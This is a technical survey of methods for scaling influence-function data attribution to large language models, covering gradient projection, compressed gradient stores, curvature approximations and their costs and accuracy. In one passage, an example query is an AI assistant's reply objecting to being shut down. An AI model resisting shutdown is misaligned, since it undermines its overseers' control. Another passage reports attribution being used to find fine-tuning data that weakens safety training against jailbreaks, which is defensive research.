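Adam's update rule treats each entry of the gradient separately and nonlinearly, so it cannot be applied after a projection has mixed the entries. On the first training step, the rule reduces almost exactly to taking the sign of each entry, so a gradient of (4, 1) gives the update direction (1, 1). If a projection subtracts the second entry from the first, projecting this update gives 1 − 1 = 0, but projecting the gradient first gives 4 − 1 = 3, which Adam's rule then turns into 1. A mask that keeps only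 the first entry gives 1 in either order.

LESS computes the update from the full adapter gradient and projects it afterwards, which works because it applies the update rule only once to each gradient. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AdamW-influence, a method that cannot use this approach. It estimates the effect of leaving an example out of one training step by following that effect through all the later steps, both in the parameters and in AdamW's running averages of the gradient and its square. At every later step, AdamW rescales each entry by a different amount, so the method has to keep track of which parameter each entry belongs to. The equivalent calculation for stochastic gradient descent is linear in the gradients, so it works with randomly projected gradients.

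Deng and colleagues therefore run the whole calculation on a random mask, using the same entries for every example and step. Without a mask, the method would need a p × 3p matrix to track how changes spread, with about 5 × 10¹⁶ entries for GPT-2. A mask of 512 entries reduces this to under 800,000. One small mask gives noisy scores, so for GPT-2 they average the scores from ten masks. At the lowest learning rate they tested on GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.48 to 0.84.

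Liu and colleagues showed that even a mask of scattered entries does not require forming the full gradient. Their library computes only the entries in the mask, directly from the factors. For 512 entries and 512 tokens, this takes about 262,000 multiplications, compared with 8.6 billion to form the gradient of a 4,096-wide layer. The library then applies Adam's rule to these entries before saving them, which it has to do during training, while the optimiser's running averages for that step are available.

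FactGraSS could in principle handle Adam in a similar way. Its small gradient consists of actual entries of the weight gradient, so the software could apply the update rule between the second and third steps. LoGra doesn't allow this because its first operation already mixes the entries.

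## Storing compressed gradients or recomputing full ones for each query

LoGra and FactGraSS both produce gradients small enough to store for later queries. A method can instead recompute the training gradients for each batch of queries, which allows it to use them in full. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library with a command for each workflow. The "build" command writes gradients to disk, usually compressed, and a later command looks up the most and least influential examples for any query. The "score" command needs the queries at the start. It streams the training sequences through the model, records their scores and discards their gradients.

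Streaming takes very little disk space. For 2 million examples and 256 queries, the scores fill about 2 GB, whereas even well-compressed gradients for that many examples can fill several terabytes.

### Recomputing gradients with EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues did not store training gradients. They fitted the EK-FAC curvature once per model and preconditioned each query gradient, then ran candidate training sequences through the model and kept only the influence scores. The pass over the training data takes the most compute, and a naive implementation would repeat it for every query. They tried two ways to reduce this computation.

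The first was to discard most of the corpus before computing any gradients. They ranked sequences by TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words, then computed influence scores for only the top 10,000. This is fast, but it can miss the most interesting results. For example, one query was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, an unfiltered search ranked a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert among the most influential sequences. The story shares a theme with the query but few words, so the filter could easily drop it. Filtering also makes queries hard to compare, because a difference between their top sequences may come from the filter and not from the model.

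Grosse and colleagues' second approach, query batching, searches unfiltered data but uses each training gradient for many queries before discarding it. A GPU can hold only a handful of full query gradients, so they approximate each preconditioned query gradient, layer by layer, as a sum of 32 outer products. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, this takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the compressed and full query gradients gave almost identical scores, and hundreds of compressed ones fit in memory. They don't compress the training gradients, whereas LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, applies low-rank compression to stored training gradients.

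Even with batching, they could search only a fraction of the corpus. To decide how much was enough, they fitted a power law to the highest scores from an unfiltered sample and used it to estimate how many sequences they needed to scan to match the ten best found with TF-IDF. For most queries, this estimate was about 5 million. They scanned at least 10 million, or about 5 billion tokens, and still expected to have missed some sequences more influential than the ones they report.

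Batching and filtering do not combine well, because each query has its own 10,000 candidates. With about 200 queries, filtering requires as many training gradients as one unfiltered pass over 2 million sequences.

### Logging once and reading the store

LoGra makes its compute-intensive pass over the training data before any query arrives. For each query, the software uses the model only to compute the query's gradient. It then projects and preconditions that gradient and compares it with the stored training vectors as it reads them from disk.

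Choe and colleagues compared this with EK-FAC on Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, using one A100. They measured throughput in pairs per second, where a pair is one training example scored against one query.

| | Training examples per batch | Queries per batch | Pairs per second | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing | 4 | 4 | 12.2 | 75 GB |
| LoGra, reading the store | 256 | 4 | 1,599.6 | 14 GB |
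| LoGra, reading the store | 256 | 256 | 79,003.9 | 15 GB |

At 12.2 pairs per second, EK-FAC would need an estimated 11,300 GPU hours to score 256 queries against the whole dataset. This implies about 500 million pairs, and so just under 2 million training examples of about 512 tokens each. LoGra would score the same pairs in 1.8 hours. Including the 59-hour logging pass, its total is about 61 GPU hours.

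In exchange, LoGra needs 3.5 TB of disk, compared with 89 GB for EK-FAC's curvature statistics. That is about 1.8 MB per example, which matches 4,096 half-precision numbers for each of the 224 weight matrices in the model's attention and feed-forward layers, so the test may have covered the attention layers after all. Choe and colleagues chose a billion tokens because their cluster could not store gradients for more, and they estimate that a petabyte would hold gradients for more than 100 billion.

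### What the 6,500-fold gain consists of

Dividing 79,004 by 12.2 gives 6,476, the source of the "up to 6,500x" improvement that Choe and colleagues still claim in the abstract of the 2025 conference version. But the rows of the table differ in query batch size as well as method. LoGra is 131 times faster when both methods use four queries per batch, and raising its query batch from 4 to 256 accounts for the remaining factor of 49.

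That second factor comes almost entirely from sharing disk reads across queries. At the measured rates, LoGra takes 81 minutes to go through the store with 4 queries and 105 minutes with 256, so 64 times as many queries take only 30% longer. Li and colleagues also found that loading gradients was the bottleneck in a separate test of LoGra, where it took 96% of the query time.

Recomputation can share its work in the same way. With 4 queries at a time, EK-FAC has to process the billion tokens 64 times to answer 256 queries, and each pass takes about 178 hours. The batch was probably this small because EK-FAC held the query gradients in full. A full query gradient for the attention and feed-forward layers takes 14 GB in half precision, so four of them and the model take about 72 GB, close to the 75 GB of memory use measured. At rank 32, each gradient would take about 170 MB, so all 256 would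 take 43 GB and fit on the same GPU as the model, with about 20 GB to spare.

A single pass could then serve all 256 queries. It would take 178 hours, plus about 60 hours for the extra inner products. These require about as many multiplications as running the model forward and backward, and the estimate assumes the speed of LoGra's logging run. The table compares the options at the 2024 price of $4 per A100 hour, excluding disk space and the fitting of EK-FAC's curvature.

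| Scoring 256 queries against a billion tokens | GPU hours | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, 64 passes with 4 queries each | 11,300 | $45,200 |
| EK-FAC, one pass with 256 queries (estimate) | 178–240 | $710–960 |
| LoGra, logging, then 64 readings with 4 queries each | 146 | $580 |
| LoGra, logging, then one reading with 256 queries | 61 | $240 |

When LoGra and EK-FAC both handle 256 queries at once, LoGra is only three or four times faster on the whole job, including logging. On later batches, when the logging is already done, it is still 100 to 140 times faster. The 6,500-fold figure is a correct ratio of two measurements, but a factor of 64 in it depends on how many query gradients the EK-FAC baseline kept in memory.

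Liu and colleagues give some direct evidence that batching works this well. They ran unprojected EK-FAC on Pythia-410M with 1,024 training sequences and a single A40. Going from 1 query to 16 increased their own library's total time from 223 to 230 seconds and Kronfluence's from 347 to 360. Bergson's time rose more, from 278 to 461 seconds, but still far less than sixteenfold. Memory was the limit, and it rose from 21 to 38 GB in Liu and colleagues' library.

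In another test, they scored 64 queries against 512 short training sequences on a 183 GB GPU, using both full and projected EK-FAC. The full version had to split the queries into groups small enough to fit in memory.

| | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per group, full EK-FAC | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| Number of groups | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Total time, full EK-FAC | 17 s | 447 s | 3,444 s |
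| Time per group | 17 s | 56 s | 215 s |
| Total time, projected EK-FAC | 15 s | 50 s | 126 s |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the full version took 27 times as long as the projected one, mostly because it split the queries into 16 groups. A single group took only 1.7 times as long as the entire projected run. On GPT-2, where all the queries fit at once, the two versions took almost the same time. Neither version used a store, so projection's advantage in this test is that it leaves room for more queries per pass.

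### When a store pays for itself

The choice between the workflows depends on how often new queries arrive. Suppose there are M query batches, each of which needs its own pass if nothing is saved. One such pass takes h_pass GPU hours, logging takes h_log, and scoring one batch from the store takes h_score. A GPU hour costs c, and disk space costs d per terabyte-hour. The store takes up V terabytes and stays on disk for H hours.

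Recomputing costs M × c × h_pass. Using a store costs c × (h_log + M × h_score) + d × V × H. The store is therefore cheaper when

M > (c × h_log + d × V × H) / (c × (h_pass − h_score)).

Choe and colleagues put the 2024 price of storage at about $0.03 per terabyte-hour, or $22 per terabyte per month. At that price, storing LoGra's 3.5 terabytes costs $77 a month, about as much as 19 hours on one A100. Logging costs $237, and scoring a batch of 256 queries costs $7.

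Compared with EK-FAC at 178 hours per pass, the threshold for a store kept for one month is 0.4 batches, so the store is cheaper from the first batch. But part of this gain comes from LoGra's faster pass, not from saving the results. A fairer comparison is with computing the same projected gradients for each batch and discarding them after scoring. If that pass takes 59 hours, the threshold rises to 1.4, and the store is cheaper from the second batch. If the store is kept for a year, it takes six batches to become cheaper.

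The number of batches needed to break even depends only on the ratio of the GPU price to the disk price. If GPU time fell to $2 an hour and disk space stayed the same price, the month-long store would still pay for itself with the second batch, but the year-long one would need ten. Faster disks would also raise the number because they cost more.

At pretraining scale, storing compressed gradients can be far cheaper than recomputing full ones. For TrackStar, Chang and colleagues built an 87 TB store for their 160-billion-token corpus and searched it for 5,415 factual queries. Recomputation would have needed 22 passes over the corpus, even with 256 queries per pass. At LoGra's logging speed on an A100, one pass over that many tokens would take about 9,500 hours and cost about $38,000, while disk space for the store would cost about $1,900 a month.

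### Few queries, or queries known in advance

Saving the gradients has no benefit when there is only one batch of queries. The software must make a full pass over the training set either way, so it can score each gradient while it is in memory, without compressing it. Quirke and colleagues say their streaming command can handle arbitrarily large training sets this way, with little disk space and no lossy compression. They recommend saving gradients in a reusable store when there are many queries.

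A large set of test questions can still count as a single query. Influence scores are linear in the query gradient, so a training example's average score over 1,000 questions equals its score against their average gradient. Researchers who want to know which data improved a model's performance on a benchmark can average the questions' gradients first, then score the training data in one pass. Bergson supports this averaging, and LESS also uses it to choose fine-tuning data. Averaging loses the scores for individual questions, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain each answer separately.

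A store is more useful when each query depends on the results of the last. Someone debugging a model may look at the top examples for one output, form a hypothesis, and test it on a slightly different prompt, so the queries cannot share a pass. With LoGra's store, each query takes a little over an hour of reading, compared with days of recomputation on the same GPU. For large stores, Bergson can also build an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds the closest vectors without comparing the query with all of them.

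### What makes a store stale

Stored gradients apply to only one checkpoint, so scoring a new one requires another logging pass over the whole dataset. Comparing 20 checkpoints of Llama3-8B on a billion tokens would take about 1,200 GPU hours of logging and 70 TB of storage to keep the gradients for all of them. If streaming processes all the queries in one batch at each checkpoint, it also makes 20 passes over the dataset but doesn't need to store the gradients.

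Changing the training loss has the same effect. Suppose the original loss covers every token of a conversation and the researcher later wants to count only the assistant's replies. Each stored gradient is a sum over all the tokens, so the researcher cannot subtract the contributions of the unwanted ones. For the same reason, one vector per example cannot show which tokens mattered. Bergson can save a gradient for every token instead, but this multiplies the size of the store by the average number of tokens per example.

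The query can change, as long as its gradient is computed at the same checkpoint. Quirke and colleagues compute a query gradient even for behaviour that no simple formula captures. They generate several responses to a prompt, have another language model rate how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and use the ratings to weight the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities. The software can then project the resulting gradient and compare it with an existing store, as it would any other query gradient.

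Adding layers to the analysis requires another pass because the store has no information about them. Leaving layers out usually requires no new pass if the store keeps each layer's compressed gradients separate, as Bergson's does. TrackStar's store combines several layers' gradients into the same numbers, so a single layer can't be removed afterwards.

If researchers store projected gradients before preconditioning them, they can change the damping or the curvature matrix later without running the model over the training data again. TrackStar relies on this. It mixes query gradients into its curvature matrix to suppress features that all of a task's queries share, so the matrix changes between tasks while the projected training gradients stay the same. Switching to EK-FAC is harder because it needs the activations and output gradients separately, and they can't be recovered from the stored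 gradients, which combine them.

If the checkpoint stays the same, new training examples do not change the compressed gradients already stored for old ones, so the software can compress the new examples' gradients with the same random matrices and add them to the store. Liu and colleagues' library identifies each example by a hash of its input tokens rather than its position, so reshuffling the dataset does not invalidate the store.

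## Making stored gradients smaller

Factor projection makes it practical to store gradients for reuse, but holding and reading them then becomes the bottleneck. With N training examples and k numbers stored per layer for each example, the store grows with N × k, and each layer's curvature matrix has k² entries. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2 with 232,585 training sequences. They used LoGra to shorten every activation and output gradient by a factor of 8, which left 1.3 million numbers per sequence and a store of 575 GiB (about 617 GB). Scoring 1,000 queries took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent reading gradients, and scoring 487 queries took just as long.

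A smaller k shrinks the store but makes the scores worse. LoGra's LDS was 0.312 with this store, 0.214 with one a quarter of the size and 0.137 with one a sixteenth. The size of the curvature matrix limits how large k can be. If LoGra shortened each side of the gradient matrix by only a factor of 4, it would keep 147,456 numbers for a feed-forward layer of GPT-2, and that layer's curvature matrix would take 87 GB in single precision. LoRIF (low-rank influence functions) allows a larger k by compressing both the stored gradients and the curvature.

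### Two vectors in place of a matrix

LoGra reduces a layer's gradient to a small matrix M with k_g rows and k_a columns. LoRIF approximates this matrix as a product,

M ≈ u vᵀ,

where u has k_g rows, v has k_a rows, and both have c columns. The store then holds c(k_g + k_a) numbers per layer instead of k_g k_a. With 64 dimensions per side and c = 1, that is 128 numbers instead of 4,096.

Any matrix M is a sum of perpendicular rank-1 pieces, each scaled by its singular value, and the best rank-c approximation keeps the c pieces with the largest singular values. For c = 1, the software finds the largest piece by power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by M to get u, multiplies u by Mᵀ to get a new v, and repeats. Each round multiplies each piece's component in v by the square of its singular value, so the largest piece soon dominates. Li and colleagues use eight rounds,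 which add almost no time to building the store.

M is a sum of one outer product per token, so its rank could be as high as 64 in this example. Low-rank storage relies on the tokens' contributions being similar, and the approximation is still crude. In GPT-2, one pair of vectors captures 38% of the squared length of the projected gradient in attention layers and 30% in feed-forward layers. Four pairs capture 68% and 49%. Of two larger open models, OLMo-3-7B has about the same figures as GPT-2, while Apertus-70B's gradients compress better, and a single pair captures 74% and 55%.

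The crude approximation reduces accuracy if k stays fixed. With each side shortened by a factor of 16, storing one pair of vectors instead of the full M lowered the LDS from 0.208 to 0.139. But it also shrank the store from 144 to 4.1 GiB, which leaves room for a larger k. Doubling both k_g and k_a quadruples k but only doubles the length of u and v, and so the store, whereas quadrupling c would quadruple the store. Li and colleagues found that the larger k improved the LDS more, for less disk space. They therefore recommend making k as large as possible before raising c.

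### The curvature in a few directions

LoRIF estimates each layer's curvature from the projected training gradients. Let G be the matrix with N rows, one for each example's k numbers. The damped curvature is GᵀG + λI, a k × k matrix. A truncated singular value decomposition of G finds the r perpendicular directions w_1, …, w_r along which the training gradients are longest in total, with singular values σ_1, …, σ_r. Keeping only these gives

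GᵀG + λI ≈ Σ_j σ_j² w_j w_jᵀ + λI.

This matrix is easy to invert. It multiplies a vector along w_j by σ_j² + λ, and a vector perpendicular to all the w_j by λ. Its inverse must therefore multiply them by 1/(σ_j² + λ) and 1/λ, which is what the following matrix does:

(1/λ) (I − Σ_j [σ_j² / (σ_j² + λ)] w_j w_jᵀ).

The general rule behind this is the Woodbury identity, which turns the inverse of a large matrix plus a low-rank one into the inverse of a small matrix. For a projected training gradient x and a projected query gradient q, one layer's influence score becomes

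(1/λ) (q · x − Σ_j [σ_j² / (σ_j² + λ)] (w_j · q)(w_j · x)).

The score is a plain inner product minus a correction for high-curvature directions. With c = 1, the inner product is (u · u′)(v · v′), where u′ and v′ are the query's vectors, so the software can compute that term without rebuilding the two matrices.

Leaving out the weaker directions does little harm because their fractions σ_j² / (σ_j² + λ) are small once σ_j² is well below λ, and the training gradients have little length along them. In the GPT-2 tests, an r far below k gave an LDS close to that of the full curvature matrix. For the feed-forward layer with 147,456 numbers, storing r = 4,096 directions takes 2.4 GB, compared with 87 GB for the full matrix. However, computing the decomposition took five hours with r = 16,384 and c = 32, whereas computing LoGra's exact matrix took 13 minutes with k a quarter as large.

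Together, the two approximations nearly remove LoGra's delay. With the same k, storing one pair of vectors per layer cut the 211 seconds to 11, and the smaller curvature cut it to 7.

### LoRIF on GPT-2

Li and colleagues compared LoRIF with LoGra at three store sizes, using 100 random subsets and five retrained models per subset. The table also includes EK-FAC, which recomputes the training gradients.

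| | LDS | Store | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, large store | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, large store (c = 32) | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, medium store | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium store (c = 1) | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra, small store | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF, small store (c = 1) | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |

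For the medium and small stores, LoRIF matches LoGra's accuracy with about a ninth of the disk space. For the large store, LoRIF is more accurate than LoGra but slower on every batch of queries, and its preparation took six hours instead of 37 minutes.

EK-FAC remains the most accurate. But when Li and colleagues kept LoRIF's largest projection and stored each M in full, the LDS rose to 0.388, though this took 2,298 GiB and 26 minutes per batch. So on GPT-2, a large enough projection loses very little accuracy, and most of LoRIF's remaining gap to EK-FAC comes from the low-rank storage.

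LoRIF also ranked above LoGra when tested against leave-one-out retraining. Li and colleagues trained on 1,024 sequences, retrained with each of 50 sequences left out in turn, and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, which required 2,550 training runs. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, and LoGra's had 0.365.

The LoRIF paper also tested FactGraSS, the mask-based method of Hu and colleagues, with stores as small as LoRIF's. At 16.6 GiB, FactGraSS had an LDS of 0.097, less than half of LoRIF's. FactGraSS mainly speeds up compression and still stores all k numbers, so it can be combined with LoRIF's low-rank step. Applying a learned mask to the activations and output gradients before that step made compression 1.4 times as fast. This left the LDS unchanged at 16.6 GiB but lowered it from 0.139 to 0.114 at 4.1 GiB.

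### LoRIF on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters

For larger models, Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. All LoRIF rows below use c = 1.

| | Each side shortened by | Tail-patch score (%) | Store | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 128 | 0.546 | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 128 | 0.495 | 81 GiB | 36 s |
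| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 16 | 0.986 | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 512 | 0.177 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 256 | 0.262 | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 64 | 0.391 | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

With the same projection as LoGra on OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF needs a twentieth of the disk space and loses about 9% of the score. With a larger projection, LoRIF nearly doubles LoGra's score and still takes less than half the space, because it stores vectors instead of the full projected matrix. For a feed-forward layer, LoGra reduces the gradient to an 86 × 32 matrix, or 2,752 numbers. LoRIF's larger projection is a 688 × 256 matrix with 176,128 entries, but one pair of vectors for it takes 944 numbers.

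These tail-patch scores are not comparable between the two models, or with those of Chang and colleagues. Li and colleagues take a single training step on the top examples together (eight for OLMo-3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B), with a learning rate they tuned by hand. On GPT-2, where they could compute both measures, gradient-based methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, also rated how relevant each method's top-ranked example was to the query. With the larger projections, it rated 18% of LoRIF's top examples for OLMo-3-7B completely irrelevant, compared with 32% of LoGra's. For Apertus-70B, the figures were 16% and 41%. Relevance matters to someone reading the results, though it is not the same as influence.

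A smaller store does not shorten the pass over the training data. Preparing the OLMo-3-7B store took 68 hours with LoGra and 72 with LoRIF's larger projection. For Apertus-70B, preparation took 180 and 200 hours, respectively, on two GPUs. The larger Apertus-70B store saves enough time to offset its longer preparation only after 295 batches of 1,000 queries, so the case for using it depends on accuracy and disk space.

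*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SimpleLoRIF to find fine-tuning examples that weaken a model's safety training. SimpleLoRIF stores 64 numbers per layer instead of a 32 × 32 matrix. It also shortens the backward pass, running it through only the last four transformer blocks, and omits the curvature correction. With these changes, it processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Removing the 20% of examples whose gradients were most aligned with unsafe responses lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%.

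The curvature affects how examples are ranked, although Reddy and colleagues argue that they can omit it because they only need a ranking. In Li and colleagues' GPT-2 tests, projected inner products without the curvature had an LDS of 0.058, compared with 0.312 for LoGra at the same projection size. The drop was smaller on OLMo-3-7B, where the tail-patch score fell from 0.546 to 0.411. SimpleLoRIF's filtering results show that its ranking is useful for filtering, but not that it would predict the results of retraining well.

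### Half-whitening and the best directions to keep

LoRIF keeps many random directions and stores an approximation of each gradient. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) addresses which directions are worth keeping before the queries are known. Its method is eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP).

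Its starting point is to split the inverse curvature evenly between the two gradients. Write H_λ for the damped curvature. The influence score is then

∇L(q)ᵀ H_λ⁻¹ ∇L(x) = q̃ · x̃, with q̃ = H_λ^(−1/2) ∇L(q) and x̃ = H_λ^(−1/2) ∇L(x).

Half-whitening divides each gradient's component along a curvature eigenvector by the square root of the damped eigenvalue. The score is then an ordinary inner product, so an error of a given length in x̃ matters equally in every direction.

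Suppose a method compresses x̃ linearly to k numbers and reconstructs it as Rx̃, where R is a matrix of rank at most k. The error in the score is then q̃ · (x̃ − Rx̃). Among queries with ‖q̃‖ ≤ 1, the error is largest when q̃ points along x̃ − Rx̃, and it then equals ‖x̃ − Rx̃‖. Minimising the squared worst-case error, averaged over the training examples, therefore means minimising the average squared reconstruction error. PCA solves this problem, so the best k numbers to store are the components of x̃ along the k directions in which the half-whitened training gradients have the largest mean square.

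The result is exact, but it concerns only the worst possible query, and real queries may be concentrated in particular directions. It also compares only linear methods that keep the same k. Rounding and LoRIF's low-rank storage are both nonlinear, so the theorem cannot show how best to use a fixed number of bytes.

### Two projections, then one bit per number

PCA on gradients with billions of entries is impractical, so EOGP approximates it in two stages for each weight matrix.

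The first stage chooses among EK-FAC's eigenvectors, which are pairs of activation and output-gradient directions. If EK-FAC describes the training gradients well, the mean square of the half-whitened gradients along eigenvector j is λ_j / (λ_j + λ), which rises with the eigenvalue λ_j. EOGP therefore keeps the m pairs with the largest eigenvalues (m = 262,144 in the tests on large models). Because it chooses pairs individually, it can leave out weak pairs that LoGra's PCA version has to keep.

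The second stage corrects the directions. EK-FAC corrects only the eigenvalues, so the retained components of real gradients can still be correlated. EOGP computes these m components for about 10,000 training examples, runs PCA on them, and keeps the top k directions, typically 2,048. This projection reconstructs the training gradients it was fitted to at least as well as keeping the top k EK-FAC eigenvectors would.

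EOGP then stores only the sign of each of the k numbers, along with one scale per weight matrix, the mean of their absolute values. For example, it stores (0.9, −1.1, 1.0, −0.6) as the signs (+, −, +, −) and the scale 0.9. For a query with components (2, −1, 1, 0), the exact inner product is 3.9, and the stored version gives 0.9 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 3.6. EOGP keeps the query's numbers at full precision because there are few queries.

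With k = 2,048, each weight matrix needs 256 bytes for the signs and 2 bytes for the scale. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has 448 such matrices, so the compressed gradient for one example takes 115.6 KB. The full gradient takes 62.4 GB in half precision, about 540,000 times as much.

### How well EOGP works

Heo and colleagues could test against retraining on GPT-2, where they compared EOGP with LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF at five sizes from 12 to 1,536 KB per example. EOGP had a higher LDS at 96 KB than any of the others had at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, which works with gradients of 162 MB. Removing EOGP's top-ranked training examples also raised the retrained model's perplexity more than removing the top-ranked examples from the other compressed methods.

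The comparison may understate LoRIF's performance. Heo and colleagues used their own implementation, a different and smaller training set, and r = 256 curvature directions. Li and colleagues used between 2,048 and 16,384 directions for the GPT-2 results in the table above.

Retraining was infeasible for the OLMo 2 models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, so the tests measure how closely each method's rankings agree with those of uncompressed EK-FAC across 1,000 candidate examples and 100 queries. EOGP agreed best at every matched storage size, and with less than 16 KB per example it remained competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage.

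Agreement with EK-FAC is only a proxy for accuracy. On GPT-2 it tracked the LDS well. Across 28 configurations, the rank correlation with the LDS was 0.95 for agreement on the top 20 examples and 0.84 for agreement on the whole ranking. But EOGP is built on EK-FAC's curvature, which could give it an advantage in a test that treats EK-FAC as the truth. To check this, Heo and colleagues gave LoGra and GraSS the same half-whitening on the 7-billion-parameter model. Both still did clearly worse than EOGP, so shared curvature does not explain the whole difference. A method could also disagree with EK-FAC because it is closer to the effect of retraining, and it would then score worse on this test.

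EOGP takes about as long as LoGra to build the store. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one B200 GPU, EOGP took 0.247 seconds per example and LoGra took 0.278, excluding the time to fit EK-FAC. Fitting the PCA took another 18 minutes. At EOGP's rate, a million examples would take about 69 hours.

The larger storage requirement comes from matrices that all examples share. Each PCA projection has 262,144 × 2,048 entries and takes about 1 GB. The projections for the whole model take 481 GB, as much as the compressed gradients of 4.2 million examples. LoGra stores 2,025 half-precision numbers per weight matrix, or 1.8 MB per example, so EOGP saves disk space overall only for stores of more than about 280,000 examples. Counting EK-FAC's eigenvectors would raise that threshold.

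The shared matrices must also be read from disk, which offsets some of the reduction in disk reading. Scoring 100 queries against only 1,000 stored examples took 60 seconds, including loading all 481 GB of matrices. Cutting k to 256 would shrink them to 60 GB. A variant from Heo and colleagues replaces the PCA with a randomised Hadamard transform, which needs no stored matrix but loses the PCA's choice of directions.

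### More directions or more precision

With a fixed amount of disk space, LoRIF and EOGP both keep more directions and store each gradient less precisely. For LoRIF, increasing k helped more than increasing c. For EOGP on the 7-billion-parameter model, scores from one-bit and 16-bit storage agreed with EK-FAC about equally well at the same k, so the space that one-bit storage saves can be used for more directions with almost no loss of agreement.

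Rounding to one bit preserves influence scores for some kinds of stored gradient but not others. Heo and colleagues compared each method's scores on GPT-2 before and after rounding. At 96 KB per example, the typical correlation was 0.92 for EOGP and 0.82 for LoRIF, but only 0.09 for LoGra with random matrices and −0.36 for LoGra with PCA. They suggest that half-whitening makes the numbers more similar in size, so replacing them all with one scale does less damage. LoGra also applies the inverse curvature after rounding, which probably magnifies errors in directions where the training gradients are small.

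Methods that use no inverse curvature do not face that problem. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) rounded the adapter gradients that LESS uses to choose fine-tuning data. Using one bit per number reduced storage for 270,000 examples from 16.5 GB to 1.03 GB. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 65.9 on three benchmarks when trained on the 5% of examples selected with one-bit gradients, and 66.2 when trained on the 5% selected with 16-bit gradients. But a random 5% gave 64.7, and results varied by about two points between runs, so this test could hardly have detected a moderate loss from rounding.

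*QLESS* also shows that two bits can be worse than one. Its basic two-bit scheme divides every number by the largest absolute value and rounds to −1, 0 or 1, so anything smaller than half the maximum becomes zero. For 8,192 normally distributed numbers, that is about 95% of them. One-bit storage has no zero, so it keeps every sign. Scaling by the average absolute value instead of the maximum largely avoids the problem.

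Low-rank storage, by contrast, depends on gradients being close to low rank. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) found a case in diffusion models where they are not. These models generate images by removing noise step by step, and the loss on one training image is an average over many noise samples and noise levels. Its gradient therefore combines many separate passes through the network, up to 250 in their experiments. Rounding the gradients to 8 bits hardly changed the ranking of training examples, while the low-rank compression that Grosse and colleagues had used for language models changed it much more.

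This test used unprojected query gradients rather than stored training gradients. Rounding to 8 bits also saves far less space than LoRIF or EOGP. At one byte per parameter, the gradients for 200 queries take 7.7 GB on a model with 38 million parameters, and a single gradient would take 8 GB on a model with 8 billion. Training gradients would therefore still need to be projected before being rounded and stored.

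## How much accuracy compression costs

Compression discards part of every gradient. Researchers usually justify this with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection roughly preserves the gradients' lengths and the distances between them. But an influence score also depends on the inverse curvature, which projection methods compute from the projected gradients, so a projection can preserve a gradient's length exactly and still give a badly wrong score.

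Suppose a model has two parameters, and the curvature H is 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Without damping, the gradient g = (0, 1) has a self-influence of 1/0.01 = 100. The projection P = (1, 1), a single-row matrix of ±1 entries, reduces g to one number, Pg = 1, which has the same length as g. But the projected curvature PHPᵀ is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so the projected self-influence is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, which is about 100 times too small. The error arises because the projection mixes in the high curvature of the first parameter, which g does not involve.

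Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that, in general, a projection without damping preserves all the scores only if it maps no nonzero combination of training gradients to zero. If it does map one to zero, that combination's self-influence falls from a positive value to zero. To avoid this, k must be at least the rank of H, which for large models is usually close to N, the number of training examples. The gradient store would then have to grow with the square of the dataset's size.

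### What damping changes

Damping reduces this error. In the two-parameter example, λ = 1 gives a true self-influence of 0.99 and a projected one of 0.50, so the projected score is half the true one, compared with a hundredth without damping. At λ = 10, the true score is 0.100 and the projected score is 0.091, a difference of 9%. But strong damping also removes most of the effect of the curvature. At λ = 10, a gradient along the high-curvature parameter has a self-influence of 0.091, almost the same as the 0.100 for one along the low-curvature parameter.

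Choe and colleagues use damping to justify the projection in LoGra. Damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with eigenvalue λ_j by λ_j / (λ_j + λ), so it already acts as a gradual cutoff for directions of low curvature. Choe and colleagues present projection as a sharper cutoff that keeps the directions in the projection matrix and drops the rest.

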